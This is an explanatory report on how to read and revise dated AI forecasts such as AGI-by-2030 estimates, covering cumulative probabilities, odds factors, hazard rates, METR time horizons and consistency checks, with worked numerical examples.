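# Public AI forecasts for 2025, 2030 and beyond: how evidence shifts the odds for different target years, and how to report the shift

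## What a dated AI forecast states

AI forecasting estimates when artificial intelligence will reach particular levels of ability. Company heads, academics, forecasting websites and small research groups publish these estimates, most often about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose name for AI that can match people across most intellectual work. Forecasters revise their estimates as new models and measurements come out, and a revision often changes the probability for 2027 by a different amount from the probability for 2035. Understanding why requires a little probability theory and a clear idea of what the forecaster was predicting.

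The blogger Scott Alexander published a fairly typical forecast in *My AI Opinions* on Astral Codex Ten in June 2026. He defined AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and gave it a 25% chance of arriving by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045.

By subtraction, Alexander also gives 25% to the years 2028 through 2034 and another 25% to 2035 through 2045. The last 25% covers both a later arrival and no arrival at all, and Alexander does not split it between them. The three figures also don't determine how the probability is spread within each period. Someone who put nearly all of the probability for 2028 through 2034 on 2028 could give the same three figures.

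"By 2027" can mean by the start of 2027 or by its end. In June 2026 the start was about six months away and the end about eighteen, so the second reading allows three times as long. For 2045 the same ambiguity hardly matters. When Eli Lifland, a forecaster at a small research group called the AI Futures Project, compiled the group's old predictions, some named only a year. Lifland assumed these meant the middle of the year, as *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* explains. From here on, "by 2028" means by the end of 2028.

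Alexander adds in a footnote that the whole forecast assumes no catastrophe, such as a nuclear war, and no international pause on AI research. That makes it a *conditional forecast*, a probability stated on the assumption that some other event does or does not happen. The assumption matters because Alexander, in the same essay, gives about a 40% chance of a US–China pause at some point before AI grows too powerful for people to stop. Anyone who repeats "50% by 2034" without the footnote makes a stronger claim than Alexander did. Forecasters can also lose track of their own assumptions. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project acknowledged that it had never been clear whether its dates allowed for government intervention, and that some members had assumed one thing while its documents implied another. It now forecasts what happens if progress goes as fast as is technically feasible.

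### Reading a forecast as a distribution

In this report, the *milestone* is the achievement being forecast, and the *target year* is the date in the forecast. A forecast of when a milestone will arrive is a probability distribution over all the dates on which it might arrive and the possibility that it never will.

Suppose that on 1 January 2027 a forecaster gives a milestone a 20% chance of arriving by 2028, 45% by 2032 and 70% by 2040, and a 10% chance of never arriving. That leaves a 20% chance that it arrives after 2040.

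| Arrival | Window probability | Chance by the end of the window | Remaining chance | Remaining chance per year, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027–2028 | 20% | 20% | 20% | 10.6% |
| 2029–2032 | 25% | 45% | 25 / 80 = 31% | 8.9% |
| 2033–2040 | 25% | 70% | 25 / 55 = 45% | 7.3% |
| After 2040 | 20% | 90% | 20 / 30 = 67% | – |
| Never | 10% | – | – | – |

The *chance by a date* is the probability that the milestone has arrived on or before that date. It cannot fall as the date moves later, because a milestone that has arrived by 2028 has also arrived by 2032. The *window probability* is the probability that the milestone arrives between two dates, which is the later chance minus the earlier one. If the chance is 20% by the end of 2028 and 45% by the end of 2032, the window probability for 2029 to 2032 is 25%.

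The *remaining chance* is the probability that the milestone arrives in a window, given that it has not arrived before the window opens. It equals the window probability divided by the probability that the milestone is still outstanding when the window opens. For 2029 to 2032, that is 25% divided by 80%, or about 31%. So a forecaster who says 45% by 2032 today is committed to saying about 31% if 2028 ends without the milestone or other relevant news.

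The fourth column rises because longer windows leave more time for success. The remaining chance per year falls from 10.6% to 7.3%. This forecaster thinks the next two years are unusually promising and expects the yearly odds to worsen if they pass without success. For a short window, statisticians call the remaining chance per unit of time the hazard rate.

The *median year* is the year by which the forecaster gives a 50% chance of arrival. The cumulative probability in the table is 45% at the end of 2032. If the forecaster spreads the 25% for 2033 to 2040 evenly, it then rises by about 3.1 points a year and passes 50% during 2034. This calculation includes the 10% chance that the milestone never arrives. If the forecast covers only the cases where it does arrive, the median is earlier, at the end of 2032. The full forecast has no average arrival date, because "never" can't be averaged with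 dates, and this is one good reason forecasters quote medians.

The *most likely year* is the single year with the highest probability. Suppose the forecaster puts 8 of the first 20 points on 2027 and 12 on 2028. No later year gets more than about 6, so the most likely year is 2028, six years before the median. The forecaster still gives an 88% chance that the milestone will not arrive in 2028.

The most likely arrival year comes before the median year because arrival cannot come earlier than today but can come any number of years late. The early probability is therefore packed into a few years, while the late probability spreads over many, forming a long right tail. For example, a forecaster might expect to wait eight years, give even odds that this guess is right to within a factor of two, and split the uncertainty equally between too long and too short. That puts 25% between four and eight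 years from now and 25% between eight and sixteen. The second range covers twice as many years, so each of its years gets half as much probability on average. If the logarithm of the wait follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the peak comes at the median wait multiplied by e^(−σ²). In this example σ is about 1.03, so the peak comes 2.8 years from now.

AI forecasts have another reason for the long tail. The AI Futures Project told a reader that its forecasters expect computing power and the number of human researchers to grow more slowly in later years, so any progress still needed by then will take longer.

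*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known example of the gap between a forecast's most likely year and its median. It describes superhuman AI arriving in 2027. Kokotajlo and colleagues later added a note that 2027 had been their most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later. Several newspapers missed this distinction.

Alexander's essay describes a "modal scenario" with AGI in 2031, three years before the 2034 median, as a long right tail would suggest. But if the probability of AGI arriving between June 2026 and the end of 2027 is 25%, then at least one of those two calendar years has a probability of 12.5% or more. For 2031 to be more likely than that, it would need more than half of the probability that Alexander gives to the whole of 2028 to 2034. Alexander probably meant a representative story rather than the most likely year.

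### Odds and Bayes' rule

Revisions are easier to compare in odds than in percentages. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not, so for a 20% chance:

0.20 / 0.80 = 0.25, or one to four.

To get back to a probability, divide the odds by one plus the odds.

Bayes' rule gives the effect of new evidence: multiply the old odds by the *Bayes factor*, which is how many times likelier the evidence is if the milestone arrives by the target year than if it does not. Suppose a new model does something that is three times likelier in the first case. The invented forecaster's odds for 2028 become:

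0.25 × 3 = 0.75, a probability of 0.75 / 1.75 = 43%.

A Bayes factor applies to one target year. For 2028, the outcomes that count as not arriving by the target year are arrival in 2030, arrival in 2050 and no arrival at all, among others. If the target year changes to 2040, arrival in 2030 counts as arriving by the target year, so the same evidence will generally have a different Bayes factor.

The *odds factor* is the new odds of arrival by a date divided by the old odds, whatever caused the change. For a single piece of evidence it equals the Bayes factor for that date. It can show differences that percentage points hide, as a forecast from August 2026 illustrates. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, forecast a milestone called Automated Coder: the point at which the leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using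 AI for coding. The AI Futures Project's model, run with Brendan Halstead's settings, gave 70% by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. Halstead found this too confident and published 60% and 80%. Both cuts come to about ten points. In odds, though, the nearer figure went from 2.3 to 1.5, a factor of 0.64, and the later one from about 9 to 4, a factor of about 0.44. Halstead's doubts hit the later date harder. (The group has since moved its forecasts earlier. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, expected an even more demanding milestone, a superhuman AI researcher, in 2027, assuming no deliberate slowdown.)

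### What counts as arrival

This arithmetic helps only if people mean the same thing by the milestone. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, separates "minimal AGI", an artificial agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform, from "full AGI", which also covers exceptional feats such as devising new scientific theories or composing symphonies. Legg expects full AGI three to six years after minimal AGI, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*. If minimal AGI arrived in 2028 and Legg were right about the gap, full AGI would arrive between 2031 and 2034, so a bet on "AGI by 2030" would win only if "AGI" meant minimal AGI.

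There is a similar gap in Alexander's definition, which concerns what AI could do. Alexander gives only a 50% chance that AI will be doing half of knowledge-work jobs within ten years of meeting that definition. A reader who takes "AGI by 2034" as a forecast about employment could be off by a decade.

Wording can change a forecast even when the definitions look equivalent. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of expert forecasts, describes a 2023 survey that asked thousands of AI researchers two similar questions. Their median answers were a 25% chance that by the early 2030s AI would do every task better or more cheaply than people, and a 20% chance that by 2079 it would be possible to automate all occupations. The researchers may have expected people to keep some jobs that machines could do, such as the priesthood, or they may not have thought very hard. Either way, the answers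 to two nearly identical questions are more than four decades apart, and few pieces of evidence would move a forecast that far.

A third party also needs some way to judge whether a milestone has been reached. The forecasting site Metaculus uses a four-part definition of AGI, and in February 2026 its forecasters gave average odds of 25% that AI would meet it by 2029 and 50% by 2033. The definition is clear, but as 80,000 Hours points out, it requires robotic skills that remote office work does not and omits the ability to carry out long projects independently. An AI could therefore transform office work without meeting the definition, or meet it and still fail at most remote jobs. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, uses a far more demanding standard, the full range of human cognitive abilities. *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (Kanchwala,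 2026) reports that he proposes testing for this by seeing whether a system trained only on what people knew in 1911 could derive general relativity. Judges could probably agree on whether a system had passed, but it is less certain that this one feat would show the full range of abilities.

Vaguer predictions can lead to disputes about whether they came true, even when they include a date and a percentage. In 2025 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. jessicata, who grades AI predictions each year on the forum LessWrong, marked this false "in the relevant sense" and rejected lines of code as a measure. A commenter replied that counting lines was a fairly natural reading of the prediction, and others disagreed about whose code should count.

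### METR's task time horizon

Many forecasts rely on the *task time horizon*, a measurement introduced in March 2025 by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models. METR times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks, runs an AI on the same tasks, and fits a curve relating the AI's chance of success to the time people take. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%, and METR also reports an 80% time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the figure measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long the AI works on them, which is usually several times shorter. An eight-hour time horizon also does not mean that AI can do a professional's day of work, because the tasks are self-contained and easy to score, and the people METR times lack the background knowledge of someone who already works on the project.

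The figure has risen so fast that in May 2026 METR added a warning that its tasks could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. A forecaster can also fix the date and predict the value such a measure will have reached by then. In January 2026 the researcher Ajeya Cotra gave a median of 24 hours for the end of the year, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40 (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). As with the eight-year wait above, the upper end of the range is further from the median than the lower end, but the ratios are nearly equal.

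Turning a time horizon into an arrival date takes further assumptions. METR (2026) found time horizons 40 to 100 times shorter on visual computer tasks than on software tasks. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Forecasters also have to decide how long a time horizon the milestone needs. Lifland and colleagues doubt that any finite time horizon would be enough for Automated Coder.

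## Why the same evidence moves near and distant years unequally

The previous section applied Bayes' rule to one target year at a time. To compare target years, let T be the date on which the milestone arrives, and count "never" as later than every date. When a forecaster sees some evidence E, the odds of arrival by date t change like this:

new odds = old odds × P(E | T ≤ t) / P(E | T > t)

The vertical bar means "given that". The fraction, called the odds factor for date t, is the probability of seeing the evidence if the milestone arrives by t, divided by the probability of seeing it if the milestone arrives later or never.

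The ratio depends on the target year t because its numerator and denominator are both averages. The numerator averages over every arrival date up to t, giving more weight to dates the forecaster thought more likely. The denominator averages over all later dates and the possibility of no arrival. Changing the target year from 2028 to 2032 moves arrivals in 2029 through 2032 from the denominator to the numerator.

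The forecaster in the earlier table gave 20% by 2028, 45% by 2032 and 70% by 2040. Suppose a company announces that it will reach the milestone in 2028, and the forecaster thinks this announcement is twice as likely if the milestone arrives by 2028 as if it arrives later or never. Or suppose theorists find a flaw in an argument that current methods will never reach the milestone, and the forecaster thinks this is twice as likely if the milestone arrives by 2040 as if it doesn't.

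| Target year | Before | After the announcement | Odds factor | After the theorists' finding | Odds factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 20% | 33% | 2.0 | 24% | 1.2 |
| 2032 | 45% | 54% | 1.4 | 53% | 1.4 |
| 2040 | 70% | 75% | 1.3 | 82% | 2.0 |

Each piece of news is two-to-one evidence about only one date. The announcement does little to raise the odds of arrival by 2040 because most of the scenarios that meet that date have arrival after 2028, and the announcement is no more likely in those scenarios.

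Evidence can be very improbable under every view and still be informative. *More lessons from the six box toy experiment* (2017), which uses draws from boxes of unknown composition to teach probability, stresses that only the ratio of the evidence's probabilities under the different views matters. Nobody could have predicted the exact wording of a company's announcement, but that doesn't change the factor of two.

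Medical statisticians have the same problem when they test whether a marker, such as the level of a protein in the blood, predicts an illness. *A comparison of landmark methods and time-dependent ROC methods* divides patients into those who have fallen ill by date t and those who haven't, and defines the marker's accuracy separately for each group. Dividing the share of ill patients who have a high reading by the share of the other patients who have a high reading gives the odds factor for a high reading. *Time-dependent ROC curve analysis in medical research* notes that the same patient can be in different groups at different times, so someone who falls ill in the fifth year counts as healthy at year three and ill at year six. A marker can therefore predict illness within a year quite well but illness within ten years badly.

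### Time passes and the milestone does not arrive

The simplest evidence is that a year has passed without the milestone. Falk, Lipson and Konold (1994), in *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search*, studied this kind of evidence with a problem about a lost letter. The letter has an 80% chance of being in a desk with eight drawers, and if it is there, each drawer is equally likely to hold it. Someone opens four drawers and finds nothing. What is now the chance that the letter is in the desk, and what is the chance that it is in the next drawer?

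This is easy to solve by imagining ten equally likely places for the letter, eight of them drawers and two outside the desk. After four drawers turn out to be empty, six places remain, four of them drawers. The chance that the letter is in the desk has fallen from 80% to 4/6, or 67%, while the chance that it is in the next drawer has risen from 10% to 1/6, or 17%. If the letter is still missing when only one drawer is left, both chances are 33%.

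In general, if the desk has n drawers and the starting chance is L, then after i empty drawers:

chance that the letter is in the desk = L(n − i) / (n − iL)

chance that it is in the next drawer = L / (n − iL)

Each drawer now stands for a year. At the start, the chance of finding the letter by the fifth drawer is 50%, and by the eighth it is 80%. After four empty drawers, those chances fall to 17% and 67%. The odds are multiplied by 0.2 for the fifth drawer and by 0.5 for the eighth, so the empty drawers lower the odds much more for the nearer target. The chance that the letter is in the fifth drawer itself rises from 10% to 17%, because the first four drawers have been ruled out.

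A similar formula works for any forecast. If the milestone arrives after t, a wait with no arrival up to today was certain. If it arrives by t, the probability of that wait is whatever share of the old chance by t lay after today. Dividing gives:

odds factor for date t = 1 − (old chance by today) / (old chance by t)

The forecaster in the earlier example gave the milestone a 20% chance by the end of 2028, 45% by 2032 and 70% by 2040. If 2028 ends without the milestone, the odds for 2032 are multiplied by 1 − 20/45 = 0.56 and the odds for 2040 by 1 − 20/70 = 0.71. The chance by 2032 falls from 45% to the 31% worked out earlier, and the chance by 2040 falls from 70% to 62.5%.

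People find this hard. Falk and colleagues gave 61 students the desk problem and an equivalent one about waiting for a late-night bus. Thirty-five saw that the overall chance falls, but only twelve also saw that the chance for the next drawer or the next five minutes rises. None of those asked for numbers got a full set right. Many held one of the starting figures fixed, insisting that the chance for the desk stayed at 80% however many drawers turned out to be empty. In a follow-up, 18 of 54 students solved the desk problem when it came with a picture of ten drawers, two of them locked. None of the 54 then solved the bus problem, which is more like waiting for an AI milestone.

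The chance of success on the next try does not always rise, though. Falk and colleagues also consider an absent-minded professor who forgets which drawers she has opened and picks one at random each time. After four failures, the chance that the letter is in the desk is 70%, and the chance of finding it on the next try is 8.8%, down from 10%. Both fall because her failures are evidence that the letter is not in the desk, but they don't rule out any drawer.

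An online copy of the chapter adds a model of AI forecasting that works more like the professor's search. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) imagine that every year someone tosses a coin of unknown bias to decide whether AI arrives. They count 56 years without success since the 1956 Dartmouth conference, which launched the field. A run that long would have a probability of 0.3% if the yearly chance were 10%, but would be unsurprising if it were 1%. The years without success therefore rule out most views on which AI is imminent, but barely change the relative chances of waits of 200 years and two million years.

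Laplace's rule of succession, which Epoch AI's *grokking semi informative priors* applies to AGI, is a similar calculation that uses only the number of years that have passed without AGI. After N such years, the chance of AGI in the next year is 1/(N + 2). The chance is therefore 1/58 after 56 years and falls to 1/59 after another year without AGI.

The drawers are a better picture if you think AI needs a limited list of advances and researchers are working through it, while the coin is better if you know nothing about what is left to do. Neither is much use alone when forecasters can measure progress directly, because both treat a year of great improvement and a year of stalled progress as the same blank year.

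### A change of pace and a one-off delay

A forecast can move later because progress is slower than expected or because of a one-time setback. METR's paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) compares the two. It starts from OpenAI's o1, which has a 50% time horizon of 39 minutes, and assumes that the horizon doubles every 218 days. At that rate, reaching a one-month horizon (167 working hours) takes eight doublings, or 4.8 years. If METR's measurements were too generous and o1's true horizon were half as long, AI would need one more doubling, which would add 0.6 years. If the doubling time were twice as long, the wait would grow by 4.8 years.

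A slower pace delays distant goals more than near ones, while a halved starting point delays them all equally. A time horizon of 78 minutes is one doubling away, and either mistake delays it by 0.6 years. A horizon of about ten hours is four doublings away, so the slower pace delays it by 2.4 years, while the halved starting point still delays it by 0.6.

The earlier forecaster who expects to wait eight years, give or take a factor of two, illustrates the effect on probabilities. Below, "slower pace" makes every possible wait 25% longer, and "delay" adds two years to each. Both move the median from eight years to ten.

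| Arrival within | Before | Slower pace | Odds factor | Delay | Odds factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 25% | 19% | 0.69 | 9% | 0.29 |
| 8 years | 50% | 41% | 0.71 | 39% | 0.64 |
| 16 years | 75% | 68% | 0.70 | 71% | 0.80 |
| 32 years | 91% | 87% | 0.66 | 90% | 0.88 |

The delay removes most of the chance for the next four years but barely changes the 32-year figure, while the slower pace cuts the odds by about 30% at every date. Reporting only the median would make the two revisions look the same.

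One year of data often fits both a faster trend and a one-time jump. In August 2025, Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety group Redwood Research wrote in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that time horizons had been doubling about every 135 days in 2025, compared with about 185 days in 2024. Greenblatt thought this might be a faster trend, but it might also be a single jump when OpenAI released its o3 model, with ordinary progress afterwards. METR's paper had raised a similar doubt about whether the gains from training models to carry out long series of actions could be a one-time boost.

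A full year at the faster rate puts AI 135 days ahead of where the older rate would have taken it. If this was a one-time jump, every later milestone arrives 135 days earlier. If the faster rate continues, a milestone one more doubling away arrives a further 50 days earlier, and a milestone eight doublings away arrives a further 400 days earlier. Whether the faster rate continues therefore makes little difference to forecasts for next year but shifts the forecast for the distant goal by more than a year.

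The pace of progress can also change before the target year. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) models the growth rate of time horizons as proportional to the growth rate of computing power used for research and training. It uses OpenAI's spending projections, under which computing power grows at roughly its historical rate until about 2028 and then more slowly. In the model, AI that can do one-month tasks half the time arrives in 2033 instead of 2029, and AI that can do them 80% of the time arrives seven years later than the simple trend suggests.

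The 80% goal is delayed more because it comes later, so more of the doublings it needs fall in the slow period. Milestones that AI reaches before 2028 are hardly delayed. Whitfill and colleagues assume that AI cannot speed up its own software research enough to make up for scarce computing power, and they say their model stops being accurate if it can. They checked one of the model's predictions on two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, and found a reasonable fit that they don't regard as decisive. Time horizons have since grown faster than the seven-month doubling they started from. By their reasoning, this should shorten the delays, because AI gets further before the slowdown begins.

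### Weight moves between scenarios

Many forecasters have more than one story about how AI will develop and aren't sure which is right. Suppose the milestone has an 80% chance of arriving by 2030 and 98% by 2045 in a fast world, and 10% and 50% in a slow world. A forecaster who thinks the two worlds are equally likely averages these figures and gives 45% by 2030 and 74% by 2045.

Evidence then comes in that is twice as likely in the slow world. The forecaster now gives the fast world one third and the slow world two thirds:

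by 2030: 1/3 × 80% + 2/3 × 10% = 33%

by 2045: 1/3 × 98% + 2/3 × 50% = 66%

The forecast drops by about twelve points for 2030 and eight for 2045. The odds within each world stay the same, but the forecaster has moved one sixth of the total weight from one world to the other, so the forecast for each date changes by one sixth of the gap between the worlds at that date. That gap is 70 points in 2030 and 48 in 2045. The pattern could reverse with a different pair of worlds. If they gave the same odds for 2030 but different odds for 2045, the same evidence would change only the 2045 forecast.

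The odds factors here are 0.61 and 0.68, weaker than the two-to-one evidence, because arrival by 2030 is a strong but imperfect sign of the fast world. It has a 10% chance of happening in the slow world and isn't certain in the fast one. The evidence would have its full strength, a factor of 0.5, only for a date by which arrival was certain in one world and impossible in the other.

The passing of time also shifts weight between the two worlds. If 2030 ends without the milestone, the probability of the fast world drops from 50% to 18%, because that world had only a 20% chance of not reaching the milestone by then. The overall chance by 2045 falls from 74% to 53%. Within each world it falls less, from 98% to 90% in the fast one and from 50% to 44% in the slow one. If the two worlds had stayed equally likely, the forecaster would still give 67%, so about two thirds of the overall fall comes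 from the shift of weight towards the slow world. Forecasters have a particular reason to take this "soon or much later" mixture seriously for AI, because limits on computing power may slow progress around 2030.

### The bar for the milestone goes up or down

Evidence can also change how much progress a forecaster thinks a milestone requires, without changing how fast they expect progress to be. Suppose a forecaster is sure that AI will reach a one-month time horizon in 2028 and a ten-year one in 2034, but thinks the milestone is equally likely to require either. After reading a study, they think it is 80% likely to require the ten-year horizon. Their probability that AI will reach the milestone by any given year from 2028 to 2033 falls from 50% to 20%, but it stays at zero for 2027 and 100% for 2034.

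A higher bar mostly lowers the odds for the years between the date when AI clears the lower bar and the date when it clears the higher one. It lowers the odds for distant years only if AI might never clear the higher bar, or might take decades to do it.

In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo lowered his estimate of the 80% time horizon needed for Automated Coder from three years to one, because a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had impressed him. He also shortened his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to four. The first change removes about 1.6 doublings, which would take a little over six months at a steady four months each, or almost nine at the old pace.

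The disagreement can be much larger than this. Lifland had estimated that a superhuman coder would need a time horizon of 125 years, while a physicist who commented on the AI Futures Project's blog suggested that one month at 80% reliability might be enough. The two estimates are about ten and a half doublings apart, which would take four years at 4.5 months per doubling and six years at seven months. Uncertainty about the pace therefore adds to uncertainty about how much the required horizon matters. Lifland and Kokotajlo expect later doublings to come faster than earlier ones, which would reduce the difference in years. Kokotajlo told the physicist that a steady trend with a lower required horizon was a reasonable alternative.

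The bar for a forecast can also include a further stage of work. In 2025, Greenblatt guessed that AI able to do one-month benchmark tasks with 80% reliability would need about two more years to fully automate research engineering. If AI reached the benchmark at the start of 2028, those two years would rule out full automation by the start of 2029 but would hardly affect a forecast for 2040.

### Probabilities near 0% and 100%

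The other reason for unequal movement is arithmetical. Suppose some evidence halves the odds at every date. A 50% chance falls by 17 points, to 33%. Chances near 0% or 100% move less, so 6% falls by 2.9 points, to 3.1%, and 95% falls by 4.5 points, to 90.5%.

For a small change, the movement in percentage points is roughly proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the old probability. This is 0.25 at 50% and about 0.05 at 6% or 95%, so the same evidence moves a 50% forecast about five times as far as a forecast of 6% or 95%.

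Percentage points can understate how much a forecast for a very near date has changed. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* put the chance of powerful AI by early 2027 at around 6%, so disappointing evidence could lower it by at most about six points. Suppose a forecaster cut the early-2027 probability from 6% to 1% and the 2033 probability from 50% to 40%. The 2033 forecast would have fallen by more percentage points, but its odds would have fallen by a factor of 1.5, compared with more than six for early 2027.

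At the high end of the probability scale, a small fall from 95% to 90.5% nearly doubles the chance that the milestone has still not arrived, from 5% to 9.5%. This matters to anyone planning for that possibility.

### When the near chance falls and the distant chance rises

Evidence can raise the odds for some dates and lower them for others, though every example so far has moved all the dates in the same direction. Suppose a forecaster gives 25% to arrival before 2029, 25% to 2029 through 2033, and 50% to a later arrival or none. Two years of steady progress follow, with no leap and no stall. The forecaster thinks this had a 30% chance if the milestone arrives before 2029, since arriving that soon would probably take a leap. It had a 90% chance if the milestone arrives between 2029 and 2033, and a 40% chance otherwise, since a later arrival would probably involve a stall.

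| Arrival | Before | Probability of the evidence | Product | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 25% | 30% | 7.5% | 15% |
| 2029–2033 | 25% | 90% | 22.5% | 45% |
| After 2033 or never | 50% | 40% | 20% | 40% |

The products add up to 50%, and dividing each by that total gives the last column. The chance before 2029 has fallen from 25% to 15%, an odds factor of 0.53, and the chance by the end of 2033 has risen from 50% to 60%, an odds factor of 1.5. The news has therefore made this forecaster's timelines neither simply longer nor simply shorter.

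The chances of arrival by a near year and by a distant year can move in opposite directions only if the evidence is more likely, or less likely, for arrival dates in the middle than for both earlier and later ones. If the evidence is less likely the later the milestone arrives, then for every date t, its average likelihood given arrival by t is at least as high as its average likelihood given arrival after t. The odds factor is then at least 1 for every date, so the chance of arrival by any date cannot fall. If the evidence is more likely the later the milestone arrives, the chance of arrival by any date cannot rise. Ordinary good or bad news can therefore change the chances for different dates by different amounts, but not in opposite directions.

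Evidence against the middle years would do the reverse, raising the chance for a near date and lowering it for a later one. For example, AI companies might borrow heavily to bring forward spending they had planned for the 2030s. This could raise the chance before 2029 from 25% to 35%. It could also lower the chance by the end of 2033 from 50% to 45%, because if the push fails, there will be less money for the years after it.

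Greenblatt came close to a split revision in August 2025. Redwood Research's post concerned full automation of AI research and development, and lowered the chance by the start of 2029 from about 25% to about 15%. Greenblatt saw a reasonable case for *raising* the chance by the start of 2033, because another year of fast growth made it safer to extend the trend. He decided that the absence of the very fast progress he had thought possible outweighed this, and lowered the 2033 figure too, from 50% to 45%. (He has since moved the near date the other way: Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) gives a little under 30% by the end of 2028.)

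### Why bad news can widen a forecast

More data makes a forecaster more certain on average, but the effect can depend on the direction of the news. A reader asked the AI Futures Project whether another year of evidence would narrow its forecast for Automated Coder. The group replied that it would probably become at least slightly more confident if the milestone came to seem nearer, or no further away, but might become less confident if the milestone came to seem further away.

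One reason is that uncertainty about a wait tends to grow with its length. A forecaster whose median is eight years, and who is unsure by a factor of two either way, puts the middle half of the distribution between 4 and 16 years, a range of 12 years. If bad news moves the median to 12 years and the factor stays at two, the range becomes 6 to 24 years, or 18 years wide. It would stay 12 years wide only if the news also reduced the factor to about 1.6. Good news that moved the median to four years would shrink the range to six years, even with the factor still at two.

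The group's other reason was that it expects computing power and researcher numbers to grow more slowly. A forecaster who is unsure by three doublings is unsure by one year if each doubling takes four months, and by two years if each takes eight. So when the milestone moves into the slower years, the same technical uncertainty spans more time. The tail of a forecast can reach into the next century. A comment under *broad timelines*, an essay by the philosopher Toby Ord, puts the 10th and 90th percentiles of Kokotajlo's forecast for superintelligence at 2027 and 2195.

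A long tail also means that a forecast can shorten even when events happen exactly as the forecaster expected. In 2026, Greenblatt concluded that time horizons on some software tasks had begun growing faster than exponentially, somewhat earlier than his median guess. According to a footnote in Redwood Research's post, his timelines would have shortened even if this had happened exactly when he guessed, because they had been long partly to allow for several things that might each go slowly.

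Suppose a milestone needs two consecutive stages of work, each equally likely to take one, two or six years. The median for each stage is two years, but the median for both together is seven, because at least one stage is more likely than not to take six. If the first stage then finishes in two years, exactly its median, the median for the milestone drops from seven years to four, and the chance of reaching it within four years of the start rises from 44% to 67%.

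## What consistent revision requires

The forecasters in the worked examples so far all started from a complete distribution, and probabilities taken from one distribution are always consistent. Real forecasters usually state their probabilities one at a time, sometimes months apart, and these can contradict each other. A reader can find many of the contradictions with two rules, without knowing when the milestone will arrive.

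### The chance by a later date cannot be lower

As the first section explained, the chance that a milestone arrives by 2035 can't be lower than the chance that it arrives by 2030. A forecaster who breaks this rule and will bet at the stated odds can lose money whatever happens. Suppose the forecaster gives 50% by 2030 and 40% by 2035. A bettor buys a ticket from the forecaster for 40 cents that pays a dollar if the milestone arrives by 2035, and sells the forecaster a ticket for 50 cents that pays a dollar if it arrives by 2030. If the milestone arrives by 2030, both tickets pay and the payments cancel, so the forecaster loses 10 cents. The loss is the same if the milestone arrives after 2035 or never, because neither ticket pays. If it arrives between 2031 and 2035, only the bettor's ticket pays, and the forecaster loses $1.10.

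Statisticians call a set of bets like this a Dutch book. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) relies on Bruno de Finetti's theorem that a forecaster's probabilities allow no Dutch book exactly when they could all have come from one distribution.

The ordering rule applies only to claims that stay true once they become true. Carlini (2024), in *You should forecast the future of AI*, asked readers of his website about 30 questions on AI in 2027 and 2030. When Carlini (2025) published the answers, the median forecast for the value of the leading AI companies was lower for 2030 than for 2027. Carlini couldn't explain this, but the forecasts are consistent, because a company worth a trillion dollars in 2027 can be worth less in 2030. Some respondents who gave low answers thought AI would become a cheap commodity, and others thought an AI takeover by 2030 would leave the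 companies worth nothing. The rule would have applied if Carlini had asked whether any AI company would have reached a value of a trillion dollars by each date, even if it later lost that value.

People often break the rule, even when estimating their own survival. *Eliciting Survival Expectations of the Elderly in Low-Income Countries* describes a survey in which older people in India gave their chances of living another one, five and ten years. Anyone who lives ten more years also lives five, so the chance cannot rise with the length of the period. Between 22% and 27% of respondents broke this rule, depending on which two periods the researchers compared. The group's answers still looked consistent overall, with 24% certain of surviving one year and only 14% certain of surviving ten. A survey of AI experts that publishes only medians could likewise hide inconsistent individual answers.

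The rule is also easy to satisfy, because 40% by 2030 and 41% by 2035 would pass. In *How generalizable is good judgment?*, Mellers, Baker and colleagues (2017) discuss "superforecasters", the top 2% of entrants each year in forecasting tournaments sponsored by US intelligence. One skill that set them apart was adjusting a probability to the length of time a question covers. In an experiment from the same research programme, some forecasters estimated the chance that Bashar al-Assad's regime in Syria would fall within three months, and others the chance that it would fall within six. Ordinary forecasters gave 40% and 41%. Together, those figures imply that if the regime survived the first three months, it had less than a 2% chance of falling in the next three. Superforecasters gave 15% and 24%, which implies about 11% for the second three months. Ordinary forecasters did better on other questions,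 but still not well enough.

An AI forecaster can run the same check by calculating the chance that a milestone arrives by the later date if it misses the earlier one. Someone who gives 40% by 2030 and 41% by 2035 is implying that a milestone that misses 2030 has less than a 2% chance of arriving in the next five years. There could be a reason for that, such as a permanent ban after 2030, but most people who give two such similar figures probably haven't thought about the years between 2030 and 2035.

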